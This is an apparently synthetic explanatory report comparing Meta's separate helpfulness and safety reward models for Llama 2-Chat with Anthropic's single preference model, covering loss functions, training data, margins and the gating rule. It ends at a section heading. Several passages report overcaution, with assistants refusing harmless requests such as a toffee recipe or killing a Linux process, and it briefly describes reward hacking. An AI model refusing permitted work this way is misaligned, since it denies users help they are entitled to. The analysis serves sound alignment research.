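# Llama 2-Chat's separate helpfulness and safety reward models compared with Anthropic's single preference model

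## How a reward model trains a chat assistant, and why helpfulness and safety can conflict

Meta trained Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat assistants released in July 2023, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people choose the better of two responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant is trained to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Meta built two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) explains that earlier work had found that the two goals sometimes trade off, and that this makes it hard for one model to score both well.

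Anthropic's earlier paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April 2022), described an assistant trained with a single reward model, which Anthropic calls a preference model. That model learned from a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements. Anthropic's "harmlessness" and Meta's "safety" both mean avoiding harmful output, though the two companies gave their annotators different instructions. Anthropic published much of its data, now known as HH-RLHF, and Meta used it to train its own reward models.

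Meta and Anthropic both observed that helpfulness and safety can conflict, and they used some of the same data, but Meta trained a separate reward model for each goal while Anthropic trained a single preference model. This report covers what the split changed, how far it explains Llama 2-Chat's reputation for refusing harmless requests, and whether Meta kept it.

### Comparisons and the pairwise loss

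RLHF starts with comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with two chatbot poems about an optimistic goldfish. Neither poem is correct or incorrect, but a reader can easily prefer one.

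A reward model starts life as an ordinary language model. The last layer of a language model gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The developers swap that layer for one that outputs a single number, the score. The reward model reads a prompt and one response, and the score should come out higher for better responses. During training it scores both responses of a comparison, and a loss function measures how badly the two scores fit the annotator's choice:

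loss = −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected)

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the chosen response. This method of converting score differences into probabilities is called the Bradley-Terry model. Anthropic's papers, including *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), write the loss as log(1 + e^(rejected − chosen)), which is the same function. Meta added its own terms to this basic loss.

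Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The difference is 1, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the difference would be −1, the probability about 0.27 and the loss about 1.31. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over many thousands of comparisons. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the strongest effect on the scores. In this example, the loss falls at a rate of about 0.73 per unit of difference for the reversed pair and 0.27 for the correct one.

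Now add 10 to both scores. The difference is still 1, so the loss does not move. Only differences count, and a score of 2.0 means nothing on its own. Bai and colleagues warn for this reason against comparing scores from different preference models directly, and they subtracted each model's average score on a common set of samples before doing so. The same problem faces anyone with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The pairwise loss sets no exchange rate between a point of one and a point of the other, so the developer has to choose one. (Meta's scores were not arbitrary in practice: Touvron and colleagues found that they rose with the quality ratings that people gave on a seven-point scale.)

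### From scores to a trained assistant

The policy is the assistant being trained. In rejection sampling, the developer draws several responses to a prompt from the policy, scores them with the reward model, and trains the policy to produce the best one, just as it would train on an answer written by a person. In Lambert's worked example, four responses to one prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the developer keeps the first. According to Lambert, successful versions have drawn 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt. Meta trained on the top-scoring responses, but Anthropic also used the term "rejection sampling" for a system that drew responses, most often 16, and showed crowdworkers the top-scoring ones without training on them, which Lambert would call best-of-N sampling. When the developer keeps one response per prompt, only the order of the scores matters, so 0.7 against 0.5 has the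 same effect as 0.7 against 0.1.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm, and it uses the size of the score as well. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the policy in small steps so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The policy then writes new responses from its changed state, and the cycle repeats. Both companies subtracted a KL penalty from the score:

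reward = score − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a single response, developers estimate it from the logarithm of how many times as likely the response is under the current policy as under the starting policy. If the response has become about 150 times as likely, the logarithm is about 5, and with β = 0.01 the deduction is 0.05. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers use the penalty because a policy that maximizes the learned score alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Bai and colleagues set the coefficient at 0.001. Since their KL typically stayed below 100, the deduction was normally under 0.1, and they thought the penalty might not be needed at all. Touvron and colleagues used 0.01 for their smaller models and 0.005 for the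 larger ones. They found that the penalty helped keep training stable and limit reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores from the reward model but low ones from people. The coefficients are not directly comparable, because Meta rescaled its scores first.

The penalty limits the damage from a reward model's errors but does not correct them. Lambert describes a recurring pattern in which the reward keeps rising during training while the quality of the responses peaks and then falls. The policy learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses that it scores highly by mistake. For example, if a reward model scores polite refusals slightly too high whenever a prompt contains the word "bomb", training will tend to produce an assistant that refuses such prompts.

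### When refusing is right and when it is wrong

Touvron and colleagues give an example in which a user asks how to rip off customers by selling them cars that don't run. The response declines, recommends honesty and suggests other sources of money. On a scale from 0 to 1, Meta's safety reward model scored this response 0.95 and its helpfulness reward model scored it 0.20. Both scores make sense because the response withheld help that the user wanted but should not have received.

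The same paper also includes an example of the opposite conflict. A response explaining how Ponzi schemes work and how their masterminds set them up scored 0.98 for helpfulness but 0.21 for safety. Meta presents the response as unsafe, though much of it could appear in an encyclopedia and it ends with a warning that such schemes are illegal. The limit of legitimate requests is partly a matter of policy and can't be settled by a scoring method alone.

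Another user asked for a recipe for Christmas crack, a home-made toffee. Llama 2-Chat replied that it could not give a recipe for a dangerous and illegal drug, and recommended addiction treatment. It also refused to help a party host make a "bomb drink". Borderline prompts like these are harmless but look unsafe because of a word or phrase. Declining them is over-refusal, or false refusal, which Touvron and colleagues define as wrongly refusing a legitimate request because of irrelevant safety concerns. An assistant that says it cannot join a video call is not over-refusing, because it lacks that ability.

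The refusals about the cars and the toffee are similar in that both decline, mention the law and offer the user something else to do. A scorer that used only the response would have little basis for rating one far above the other, so a good scorer has to judge the request too. Bai and colleagues suggested that their mixed preference model might in effect first classify the request as helpful or harmful in kind and then score the response accordingly. Touvron and colleagues thought a single model had a difficult task because it has to pick the better response and also tell adversarial prompts from safe ones. They argued that using two models would make this easier.

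That argument is plausible for each scorer's accuracy, but it is less clear that separate scorers help with the Christmas crack request. A safety reward model that gives the toffee refusal a high score is correct about safety, because the refusal hurts nobody. The high score becomes a problem if training uses the safety score for that prompt. Using two reward models therefore shifts much of the judgement about the request from the scorers to whatever rule chooses between their scores.

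Users complained publicly about over-refusal soon after Llama 2-Chat's release. Lambert recalls people saying that several 2023 models had had "too much RLHF", especially Llama 2's chat models. A common test was to ask how to kill a Linux process, which means to stop a running program. In Lambert's example, the assistant refused to help harm Linux processes "or any other living being". Anthropic's Claude 2.1 gave a similar refusal later that year to a user who wanted to stop Python processes on a server, so the problem was not limited to Meta's models. Lambert attributes these failures partly to how the companies deployed the models, including the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation. He also thinks it is inaccurate to blame the training method, and says that the developers' data guidelines and the training together set the balance between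 caution and other abilities. If he is right, the number of Llama 2-Chat's refusals is weak evidence about its reward models until someone separates out the effects of the prompt and the data.

### Labels, models and the rule that combines them

The phrase "separate reward models" can cover three decisions, and a developer can make each of them independently of the others.

Annotators can label helpfulness and safety separately or give a single overall verdict. Meta used an overall verdict when it tested its finished assistant against rivals, asking which response was better, "helpful while also being safe and honest". But both companies separated the goals when they collected training data. Anthropic's crowdworkers either asked for help and picked the more helpful response, or tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful one. Meta's annotators followed separate guidelines for each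 goal, which Touvron and colleagues justified as a way to give them clearer instructions. Because this reason concerns the annotators, it would apply even if a single reward model could learn both goals perfectly.

Separate labels for helpfulness and safety do not require separate reward models. Anthropic trained a single model on both kinds of comparison, whereas Meta trained one model for each.

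The two approaches also differ in how scores become a reward. A single preference model gives one score, and the balance between helpfulness and safety depends on how much of each kind of data goes into training. With two models, developers need a rule for turning two scores into one reward. They could average the scores, weight them, take the lower one, or switch between them. Meta chose a gating rule that uses the safety score for some responses and the helpfulness score for the rest.

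The rule for using the two scores can matter as much as the reward models that produce them, because changing only the rule can change which response rejection sampling keeps. For example, one prompt might draw a refusal with the scores from the car example (safety 0.95, helpfulness 0.20) and a full answer with the scores from the Ponzi example (safety 0.21, helpfulness 0.98). A plain average gives the refusal 0.575 and the answer 0.595, so rejection sampling would keep the answer. It would also keep the answer if it used only the helpfulness score, but it would keep the refusal if it used only the safety score.

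Anthropic and Meta agreed on separate labels but differed on the other two decisions. They also used different language models, guidelines and amounts of data, so comparing the finished assistants cannot show which differences mattered. An experiment could test this by changing the number of reward models while using the same comparisons, or by changing the rule while using the same two reward models.

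## How Anthropic's single preference model was built in 2022

Anthropic collected its helpfulness and harmlessness labels through two versions of the same chat interface. A crowdworker typed a message, the interface showed two responses, and the worker picked one. The conversation then continued from the chosen response, so a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. In the helpfulness version, workers asked for advice, information or help with a written task, and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness version, they red-teamed the model, deliberately attacking it to find its faults, and picked the more harmful response.

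### Why workers picked the worse response

Red-teaming workers picked the more harmful of two responses, so Anthropic had to reverse their labels before training to make the less harmful response count as the better one. Suppose a worker asks how to rob a bank, gets one refusal and one list of tips, and picks the tips as more harmful. The training data then lists the refusal as the chosen response and the tips as the rejected one. Training uses the same loss function for this comparison as for a helpfulness comparison.

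*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the red-teaming in detail and gives a practical reason for showing workers two responses and having them pick the more harmful one. A language model's responses vary between samples, so seeing two gives a worker twice as many chances to catch a harmful one. In early trials, Bai and colleagues had instead asked workers to provoke harmful behavior but pick the least harmful response, which confused workers and often led to errors in the data.

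Under this arrangement, helpfulness conversations tended to get better from turn to turn, because each one continued from the better response, while red-teaming conversations got worse. As a result, the data after the first turn contained almost no examples of sophisticated answers to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. They thought models mostly learned from this data what not to do, and they partly blamed it for early policies that recommended therapy to anyone who sounded displeased. They planned to have workers pick the best response in future. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, published in December 2022, instead used no human labels of harmful outputs.

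### What counted as helpful or harmful

Anthropic largely let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Ganguli and colleagues did not define "harmful" because they considered it complex and subjective. Workers interpreted it broadly. *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an audit of the published data by Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), found attacks about theft, drugs, racist language, private addresses and harmful pranks. It also found messages that were hardly attacks, such as a question about whether time only flows forward.

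The helpfulness and red-teaming tasks overlapped. In the detailed instructions for the helpfulness task, Anthropic told workers that the assistant should politely refuse to help with anything highly inappropriate. In a later message, it suggested that these workers also try requests that only seem bad, such as rewriting an angry email full of curse words to be friendly, in order to separate helpfulness from harmlessness more precisely. The helpfulness data may therefore include some borderline prompts, though Bai and colleagues give no count. In the same message, Anthropic suggested treating factual errors on important questions as harmful when red-teaming.

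Anthropic chose its regular workers by how well they wrote, because it expected people who held interesting conversations to judge responses well too. It did not screen them for agreement with its own labels. Having workers rate each other's conversations did not help much, since people who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. When Anthropic's researchers labelled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Bai and colleagues call this poor compared with similar projects. Many pairs were probably close calls, so the disagreement does not mean that 37% of the labels were wrong. Still, the preference model learned to predict these workers' choices, which on many pairs differed from those Anthropic's own staff would have made.

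The interface also let workers indicate how strongly they preferred a response. Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and gave all the others equal weight. A mild preference for one recipe over another therefore counted as much as a strong preference for a refusal over instructions for violence.

### Where the comparisons came from

Anthropic collected the data in three rounds, with a better assistant each time. The first assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters, trained by context distillation, which teaches a model to behave as though a long prompt of good example conversations always came first. In the second round, Anthropic used rejection sampling, with a preference model to choose which of that assistant's responses the workers saw. In the last round, workers mostly talked to RLHF-trained models, which Anthropic replaced roughly every week for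 about five weeks.

| Set | Assistant | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | Same model, best of several responses | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | RLHF-trained policies | 22,000 | None |
| Total | | 118,000 | 44,000 |

Most of the paper's experiments used only the base and rejection-sampling sets, in which about 69% of the comparisons were about helpfulness. The helpfulness data got better as the assistants improved, because workers were then choosing between two fairly good responses. Almost all the harmlessness data came from the first assistant.

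Chehbouni and colleagues audited about 4,200 responses that the data lists as the less harmful of a pair. Only 11.8% were refusals on safety grounds or explanations of why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the assistant had failed, for example by misunderstanding the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful but had been chosen because the alternative was worse. In one conversation, a user posing as a detective wants to frame a homeless man for murder. In the response marked as less harmful, the assistant asks whether the user has any homeless friends to choose from. These categories involve judgement, so when the auditors labelled 400 responses a second time, they reached only moderate agreement on individual cases, though the overall shares hardly changed.

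A reward model can still learn from two bad responses if the label ranks them correctly. Failed responses such as "I don't understand the question" are a bigger problem because they can encourage over-refusal. If such a response often beats a harmful answer, the preference model learns to score it highly on suspicious prompts, and it gets few examples showing that a thoughtful refusal would be better still.

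### One model and one score

Bai and colleagues trained preference models in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the one before. Every model went through three stages:

1. Ordinary language-model training on a large body of text.
2. Preference model pretraining, on comparisons built from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. This gave the model practice at ranking text before it saw any of the crowdworkers' labels, which were much scarcer.
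3. Fine-tuning on the crowdworkers' comparisons, in a single pass to limit overfitting, and with a learning rate a tenth of the one used in the second stage.

In the last stage, Anthropic mixed the helpfulness comparisons with the reversed harmlessness comparisons. By default both kinds of comparison had equal weight in the loss, so the more numerous helpfulness comparisons had more influence. (It also tried other mixtures and weights, which affected small models' accuracy more than large ones'.)

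Ganguli and colleagues trained each preference model on both helpfulness and harmlessness because the two goals conflict. They point out that a model can be perfectly harmless by refusing everything, so training a policy only on a harmlessness score would do little to make it helpful. They report that training on both goals did not reduce the preference models' accuracy on harmlessness.

The preference model's input doesn't include the task or the worker's instructions, so the model has to infer from the conversation whether help or caution should earn the higher score. For example, a user might ask for help selling cars that don't run, and get one response with sales advice and another that refuses. In a helpfulness conversation, a worker might well have picked the sales advice. A red-teamer would have marked that response as more harmful, and the reversed label would favor the refusal.

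The two kinds of prompt in this data may have been too easy to tell apart, because they looked so different. Chehbouni and colleagues found that the helpfulness conversations were often about cooking, history or holidays, while slurs and words for crimes were typical of the harmlessness conversations. Apart from general talk between user and assistant, the two parts had no topic in common. Bai and colleagues could also separate the prompts using their language models' internal representations. They measured how far a prompt's representation lay from those of typical helpfulness prompts. Given one prompt of each kind, this measure identified the red-teaming prompt about 85% of the time, without using any red-teaming examples. With ten such examples, a detector trained on the same representations reached about 94%.

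So a preference model could do well on this data by treating alarming words as a sign that caution is needed. That shortcut would cause few errors on a test set drawn from the same conversations, but it would fail on the request to kill a Linux process, which is harmless despite the alarming word. The data alone cannot show how much Anthropic's models relied on this shortcut.

### From the score to the reward

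Anthropic used the preference model's raw score, minus a very small KL penalty, as the reward. It started the policy from a context-distilled model and trained it directly with PPO, whereas some other developers first trained theirs on answers written by people.

For PPO training, Anthropic took 137,000 prompts from the comparisons and removed the responses. It generated another 369,000 by showing a large language model about ten good messages from people and asking for more. The policy learned about equally fast from both kinds, so Anthropic combined them. The developers could also shift the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness by changing the mix of prompts, without changing the preference model. When policies became too cautious, the developers increased the share of helpfulness prompts.

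Bai and colleagues admit that there was "no good reason" to use the raw score directly, and say they did so because earlier work had. In a footnote, they suggest that penalizing bad behavior more strongly might be better, because it could improve the model's worst outputs. PPO raises the average reward, which can be high even if a few responses are very bad. For example, a policy that scores 2.0 on 99 prompts and −5.0 on one averages 1.93, so training would favor it over a policy that scores 1.9 every time, even if the −5.0 response gave instructions for a serious crime.

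A steeper penalty for low scores would change that, but it would also punish clumsy, harmless answers, because a low score on a single scale can mean that a response is dangerous or merely useless. With a separate safety score, a developer could apply the steeper penalty to harmful responses alone. Anthropic left the idea for future work.

### What Anthropic released, and its warnings

Bai and colleagues published their paper in April 2022, when the helpfulness comparisons were already public, and promised to release the harmlessness comparisons later. Both sets, which together make up HH-RLHF, were available by July 2023, when Meta listed them among its training data. The published version has 160,800 comparisons for training and 8,552 for testing, according to Chehbouni and colleagues, and about 73% of them concern helpfulness. Later in 2022, Ganguli and colleagues added a separate collection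 of 38,961 red-team attacks, each a whole conversation, to the same online repository. They offered the collection for uses such as studying attacks and building classifiers of harmful text.

Bai and colleagues wanted other developers to share such data too, but they warned that the harmlessness half of theirs was "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior", and that the difference between the two halves created subtle problems for RLHF. They advised anyone training a harmless assistant to collect new data, with workers picking the response that moves the conversation in a better direction.

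An experiment by Chehbouni and colleagues supports the warning. They trained three older language models on HH-RLHF with direct preference optimization, which trains a model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. They then tested the models on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts. Models trained only on the helpfulness half of the data refused almost nothing. Models trained on both halves refused 44% to 63% of the unsafe prompts, but also 16% to 34% of the safe ones. When asked how to terminate a contract, one of these models apologized and said it didn't understand the question.

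These models had fewer than 3 billion parameters, and the auditors counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so the percentages include replies in which the model was merely confused. They are weak evidence of how often a large assistant would refuse, but they show that training on comparisons like Anthropic's can produce over-refusal even without a reward model.

Bai and colleagues attributed part of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness to how they collected their data, though they expected some of it to be real. This warning spread less widely than the data. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite Anthropic's paper and found that half mention the conflict as the downside of safety. They include Meta's Llama 2 paper as an example.

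## How Meta's two reward models were built and combined in 2023

Meta said it trained two reward models because of the trade-off between helpfulness and safety that Anthropic had reported in 2022. Touvron and colleagues don't describe trying a single model on the same data first.

An appendix gives Meta's own evidence of the tension between helpfulness and safety. The researchers scored responses from their safety test set with both reward models and plotted the scores against each other. Some responses that annotators had labelled safe scored high for safety and low for helpfulness, while some labelled unsafe did the opposite. The appendix prints two examples in full, the refusal to help a user cheat car buyers and the explanation of Ponzi schemes, which Touvron and colleagues say they picked to illustrate the tension. The plots confirm that the two scores can disagree, but they cannot show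 that a single model would have done worse, because two models trained to judge different things should sometimes disagree.

### Written guidelines and a safety label

Meta's annotators began each comparison by writing a prompt. Two versions of the model answered it at different temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are), and the annotator had to pick the better response. The annotator then rated that response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better, using the last option when unsure as well. Meta preferred this format to more elaborate ones mainly because it brought in a wider variety of prompts.

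For the helpfulness data, Meta's annotators picked the response that better fulfilled the request and supplied the information. For the safety data, they wrote prompts that they thought would provoke unsafe behavior, then picked the safest response under Meta's guidelines. Bai and colleagues had asked their red-teamers to pick the more harmful response, so Anthropic, unlike Meta, had to reverse those labels.

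Under the safety guidelines, each prompt combined a risk category with an attack vector. The risk categories were criminal activities, hateful or harmful activities (self-harm and eating disorders, for example), and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine, money and law. The attack vectors included false premises, misspellings, metaphors, role play and languages other than English. A good answer, according to the guidelines, should first deal with any immediate danger, then explain the risks of what the user has asked for, and add further information if possible. This is close to the "hostage negotiator" that Anthropic had wanted but had almost no examples of.

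Meta also screened annotators for agreement with its own judgement. In one test, candidates had to match Meta's answers on 80% of questions, some about sensitive topics. In another, they had to match Meta's gradings and rankings on more than 26 of 31 questions. Anthropic had chosen its regular workers for their writing and had let them decide what counted as harmful. Meta's labels therefore probably follow one company's policy more closely, while Anthropic's reflect its workers' varied opinions. Consistent labels are easier to learn from, but they also consistently pass on any excess caution in the policy.

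Some of Llama 2-Chat's caution came from the first stage of training, before either reward model was used. In that stage, the model learned to imitate answers written by annotators. Touvron and colleagues told the annotators to put harmlessness ahead of being informative or helpful for any prompt that might lead to a problematic response. In one printed example, a user asks for a brutal, sweary roast of themselves, and the annotator refuses and recommends constructive feedback.

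For the safety comparisons, annotators supplied one more piece of information, a label that sorted each pair by whether its responses were safe:

| Pair | Share of Meta's safety comparisons |
|---|---|
| Chosen response safe, rejected response unsafe | 18% |
| Both responses safe | 47% |
| Both responses unsafe | 35% |

Only the first row contains pairs with one safe and one unsafe response by Meta's standard. In the remaining 82%, the annotator ranked two safe responses or two unsafe ones. If both were unsafe, the annotator presumably chose the less bad one, while the choice between two safe responses may reflect tone, detail or usefulness.

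The table has no row for pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because Meta left them out of the safety reward model's training data. Touvron and colleagues say they expected people to prefer the safer response anyway, and they don't report how many pairs they dropped. Many of these may have been mistakes, but others could have held useful information about over-refusal. For example, an annotator might have preferred a useful answer that broke a minor part of the guidelines to a needless refusal.

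### Where Anthropic's data went

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons of its own in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last. Touvron and colleagues don't divide the total between helpfulness and safety. In a post written as Llama 2 came out, Lambert tried to estimate the cost at market rates, and the figures in his revised text range from about $8 million to $25 million.

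Meta collected comparisons weekly because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly once the policy produces responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. Before each new round of tuning, Meta gathered new comparisons from the latest policy. Anthropic had done the same for helpfulness, but almost all of its harmlessness comparisons came from its first assistant. As Llama 2-Chat improved, Meta's annotators marked more and more pairs as negligibly different because they were choosing between two good responses.

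Meta also trained its reward models on public datasets, including HH-RLHF. It first used them to start training while it was still collecting its own data. It kept them because it saw no harm from them and its researchers thought more varied data might help the models generalize and make them harder for the policy to exploit.

| Data | Comparisons | Helpfulness reward model | Safety reward model |
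|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Helpfulness | 1,418,091, together with Meta Safety | All | Part of a 10% share |
| Meta Safety | (counted above) | A sample | All |
| Anthropic Helpful | 122,387 | A sample, with other public data | Part of the 10% share |
| Anthropic Harmless | 43,966 | Possibly a sample, with other public data | All |
| Other public datasets | 1,336,459 | A sample | Part of the 10% share, where about helpfulness |

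Meta trained the safety reward model on all its own safety comparisons and all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, which together made up 90% of the data. The other 10% was helpfulness data from Meta and public sources. Lambert mistakenly took the 90% to refer to Anthropic's data and remarked that Meta hardly explained why it was needed. His complaint is partly fair, because Meta gives only general reasons for keeping public data and none specific to Anthropic's harmlessness set. The researchers do explain the 10% by saying that it especially improved accuracy on pairs in which both responses were safe, where a judge needs some idea of what makes an answer useful.

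The recipe for the helpfulness reward model is less clear. Meta used all its helpfulness comparisons, "combined with an equal parts of the remaining data" drawn from Meta Safety and the public datasets. This could mean that the other data matched the helpfulness data in size, or that Meta Safety and the public datasets contributed equally to the added data. Either way, the model also trained on safety comparisons. Anthropic's data can only have been a small part of the training data. Its two sets make up about 11% of the public comparisons, while Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplies 69%, and a uniform sample would keep roughly those shares.

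Meta trained both of its reward models on a mixture of helpfulness and safety comparisons, but the models differed in their weights, data proportions and loss functions. Anthropic also trained its preference model on a mixture, in which roughly 70% of the comparisons were about helpfulness. Calling Meta's design "separate" and Anthropic's "mixed" therefore exaggerates the difference in their data, though not in the scores their models produced.

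Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons probably mattered far more to the safety model than their 1.5% share of all the data suggests, because they may have been nearly a quarter of its safety data. That fraction is a guess based on an experiment on the amount of safety data, in which Meta used roughly 0.9 million helpfulness samples and 0.1 million safety samples. If Meta's comparisons were split the same way, Meta Safety had about 140,000 of them. Anthropic had warned other developers about the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, and Chehbouni and colleagues found that many of its preferred responses were confused or still harmful. Its responses were also short, averaging 46 tokens compared with 234 in Meta's data. Meta followed Anthropic's advice to collect better data, but also trained on the old data.

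Touvron and colleagues started both reward models from checkpoints of the chat model, so that the reward models would contain the same information as the model they scored. Without that information, a reward model might give a high score to an invented fact because it could not identify the fact as false. The team trained each reward model for only one pass over the data, because longer training led to overfitting.

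### The margin: using the strength of a preference

Anthropic had discarded its weakest preferences and counted all the others equally. Meta used the four-point rating to change the loss function:

loss = −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected − margin)

The margin depends on the rating. Meta tried two sets of margins for the four ratings, which run from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better": a small set of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and a large set of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

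If the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0, the loss with no margin is about 0.31. If the annotator marked the chosen response as significantly better, the small margin cancels the 1-point difference and raises the loss to 0.69, while the large margin raises it to 2.13. Training then pushes the two scores further apart, and the loss returns to 0.31 when the gap reaches 2 points with the small margin or 4 with the large one. If the annotator marked the difference as negligible, the margin is zero and the loss stays at 0.31.

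Adding a margin slightly raised the reward model's accuracy on Meta's helpfulness test set, from 62.5% to 63.0% with the small margin and 62.9% with the large one. The gain came mostly from "significantly better" pairs, where accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.4% with the small margin and 80.7% with the large one. The large margin slightly lowered accuracy on the closest pairs. The paper gives no error estimates for these figures, so an overall gain of about half a point is weak evidence that the margin helps.

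Adding a margin also pushed scores towards the two ends of the scale, and the large margin did so more. This side effect may matter more for training. Touvron and colleagues point out that PPO can be sensitive to changes in how rewards are distributed, and they recommend work on calibration. They report the margin tests only for the helpfulness model and do not say what margin they gave to comparisons from public datasets, which lack Meta's four-point rating.

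### The auxiliary loss: making low scores mean "unsafe"

The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so it doesn't set a cut-off between safe and unsafe responses. A model trained this way can correctly rank a bad response above a worse one and still give both high scores, which is a serious limitation when a developer wants to use a threshold.

Meta labeled the safety of each response separately, which supplied the missing information. Besides training the safety reward model to rank pairs, the researchers added an auxiliary loss that trained it to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. They describe the loss's purpose and results but give no formula. Anthropic's comparisons have no safety labels, so the extra loss presumably applied only to Meta's own data.

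| Result on Meta's safety test set | Without auxiliary loss | With auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all pairs | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy, safe response chosen over unsafe | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, both safe | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Accuracy, both unsafe | 59.5% | 59.9% |
| Share of unsafe responses scored below 0.5 | 73.0% | 90.4% |

The ranking hardly improved, as expected, since ranking was not the problem. The large change is in the last row, where the share of unsafe responses scoring above 0.5, the midpoint of the scale, fell from more than a quarter to less than a tenth. Some of this gain could have come from the model scoring all responses lower, which would also produce more false alarms. Meta does not report how many safe responses scored below 0.5, and the accuracy figures cannot show whether this happened, because lowering every score by the same amount leaves the ranking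 unchanged.

When both responses in a pair were safe, the safety model picked the one people preferred 56.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of these pairs were close calls on which no scorer could do very well. But the result is also relevant to over-refusal, because a needless refusal and a good answer to a harmless question are both safe, and the safety score is a poor guide to which one people prefer. This weakness would matter little if a different score decided between them.

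### The gating rule

Which score decides depends on two conditions. Meta had tagged some of the prompts in its training data as likely to draw an unsafe response. During PPO, each response got a combined score by this rule:

- If the prompt has a tag, or if the response's safety score is below 0.15, use the safety score.
- Otherwise, use the helpfulness score.

The rule uses only one of the two scores for each response. It uses the safety score for tagged prompts, and the helpfulness score for untagged prompts as long as the safety score is at least 0.15.

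The 0.15 threshold is meant to catch unsafe responses to prompts that nobody had tagged. On the safety test set, its precision was 0.89, so annotators had labelled 89% of the responses below it as unsafe. Its recall was 0.55, so it missed 45% of the unsafe responses. A higher threshold would have caught more of them but raised more false alarms. The misses matter only for untagged prompts, because responses to tagged prompts always get the safety model's score. If an unsafe response to an untagged prompt scores above the threshold, it gets the helpfulness model's score instead.

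The threshold's precision of 0.89 may overstate how well it works on ordinary prompts. Meta measured it on a test set full of attacks, and Meta's safety labels imply that about 44% of the responses in such data were unsafe. With that share, a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 mean that the threshold wrongly caught about 5% of safe responses. If the same error rates held for ordinary prompts, and only 1% of responses to them were unsafe, fewer than one in ten of the responses below the threshold would be unsafe. The error rates probably wouldn't hold, because a safe answer to an ordinary question should be easier to recognize than a safe answer to an attack. Meta needed the threshold for ordinary prompts but published no figure for them.

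The combined score also changes abruptly at the safety threshold. Suppose two responses to an untagged prompt both score 0.90 for helpfulness. The one with a safety score of 0.16 gets a combined score of 0.90, while the one with a safety score of 0.14 gets 0.14. This strongly deters responses that fall below the threshold but gives no incentive to stay well above it.

For an unsafe reply, the rule replaces the helpfulness score with the safety score rather than taking the lower of the two, so an unsafe reply can outscore a safe one when both are useless. On an untagged prompt, a safe but useless reply might get its helpfulness score of 0.04, while an equally useless and unsafe reply with a safety score of 0.10 would get 0.10. Taking the lower score would have avoided this. Nothing in the paper suggests that it caused trouble in practice, and a reasonably good policy can earn far more than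 either score.

After the rule has picked a score, Meta transforms it and subtracts the KL penalty:

reward = whiten(logit(combined score)) − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

The reward models' published scores lie between 0 and 1 because Meta passed the raw output through the sigmoid. The logit function, log(s/(1 − s)), reverses this, turning 0.50 into 0, 0.95 into about 2.94 and 0.98 into about 3.89. It enlarges differences near the ends of the scale, so moving from 0.95 to 0.98 adds about eight times as much reward as moving from 0.50 to 0.53. A policy that already writes very safe responses to tagged prompts can therefore still gain much more reward by making them safer.

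Whitening then puts the scores on a standard scale, usually by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the batch's standard deviation. Touvron and colleagues found this important for stability and for balancing the score against the KL penalty. After whitening, a KL deduction of 0.05 is always a twentieth of a standard deviation, so its size relative to the scores is fairly fixed. Anthropic used raw scores, which had no such fixed unit.

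In the published formula, whitening comes after the gating rule, so Meta whitened safety and helpfulness scores together. The formula doesn't put the two models' scores on a common scale first. If safety scores were typically more extreme than helpfulness scores, prompts tagged for safety would influence the policy more than untagged ones. Any design with two reward models has to weigh one against the other. The gating rule meant Meta never had to decide how much helpfulness a point of safety was worth within a single response, but the spread of the two models' scores still determined that trade-off across a batch.

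### The rule applied to Meta's published scores

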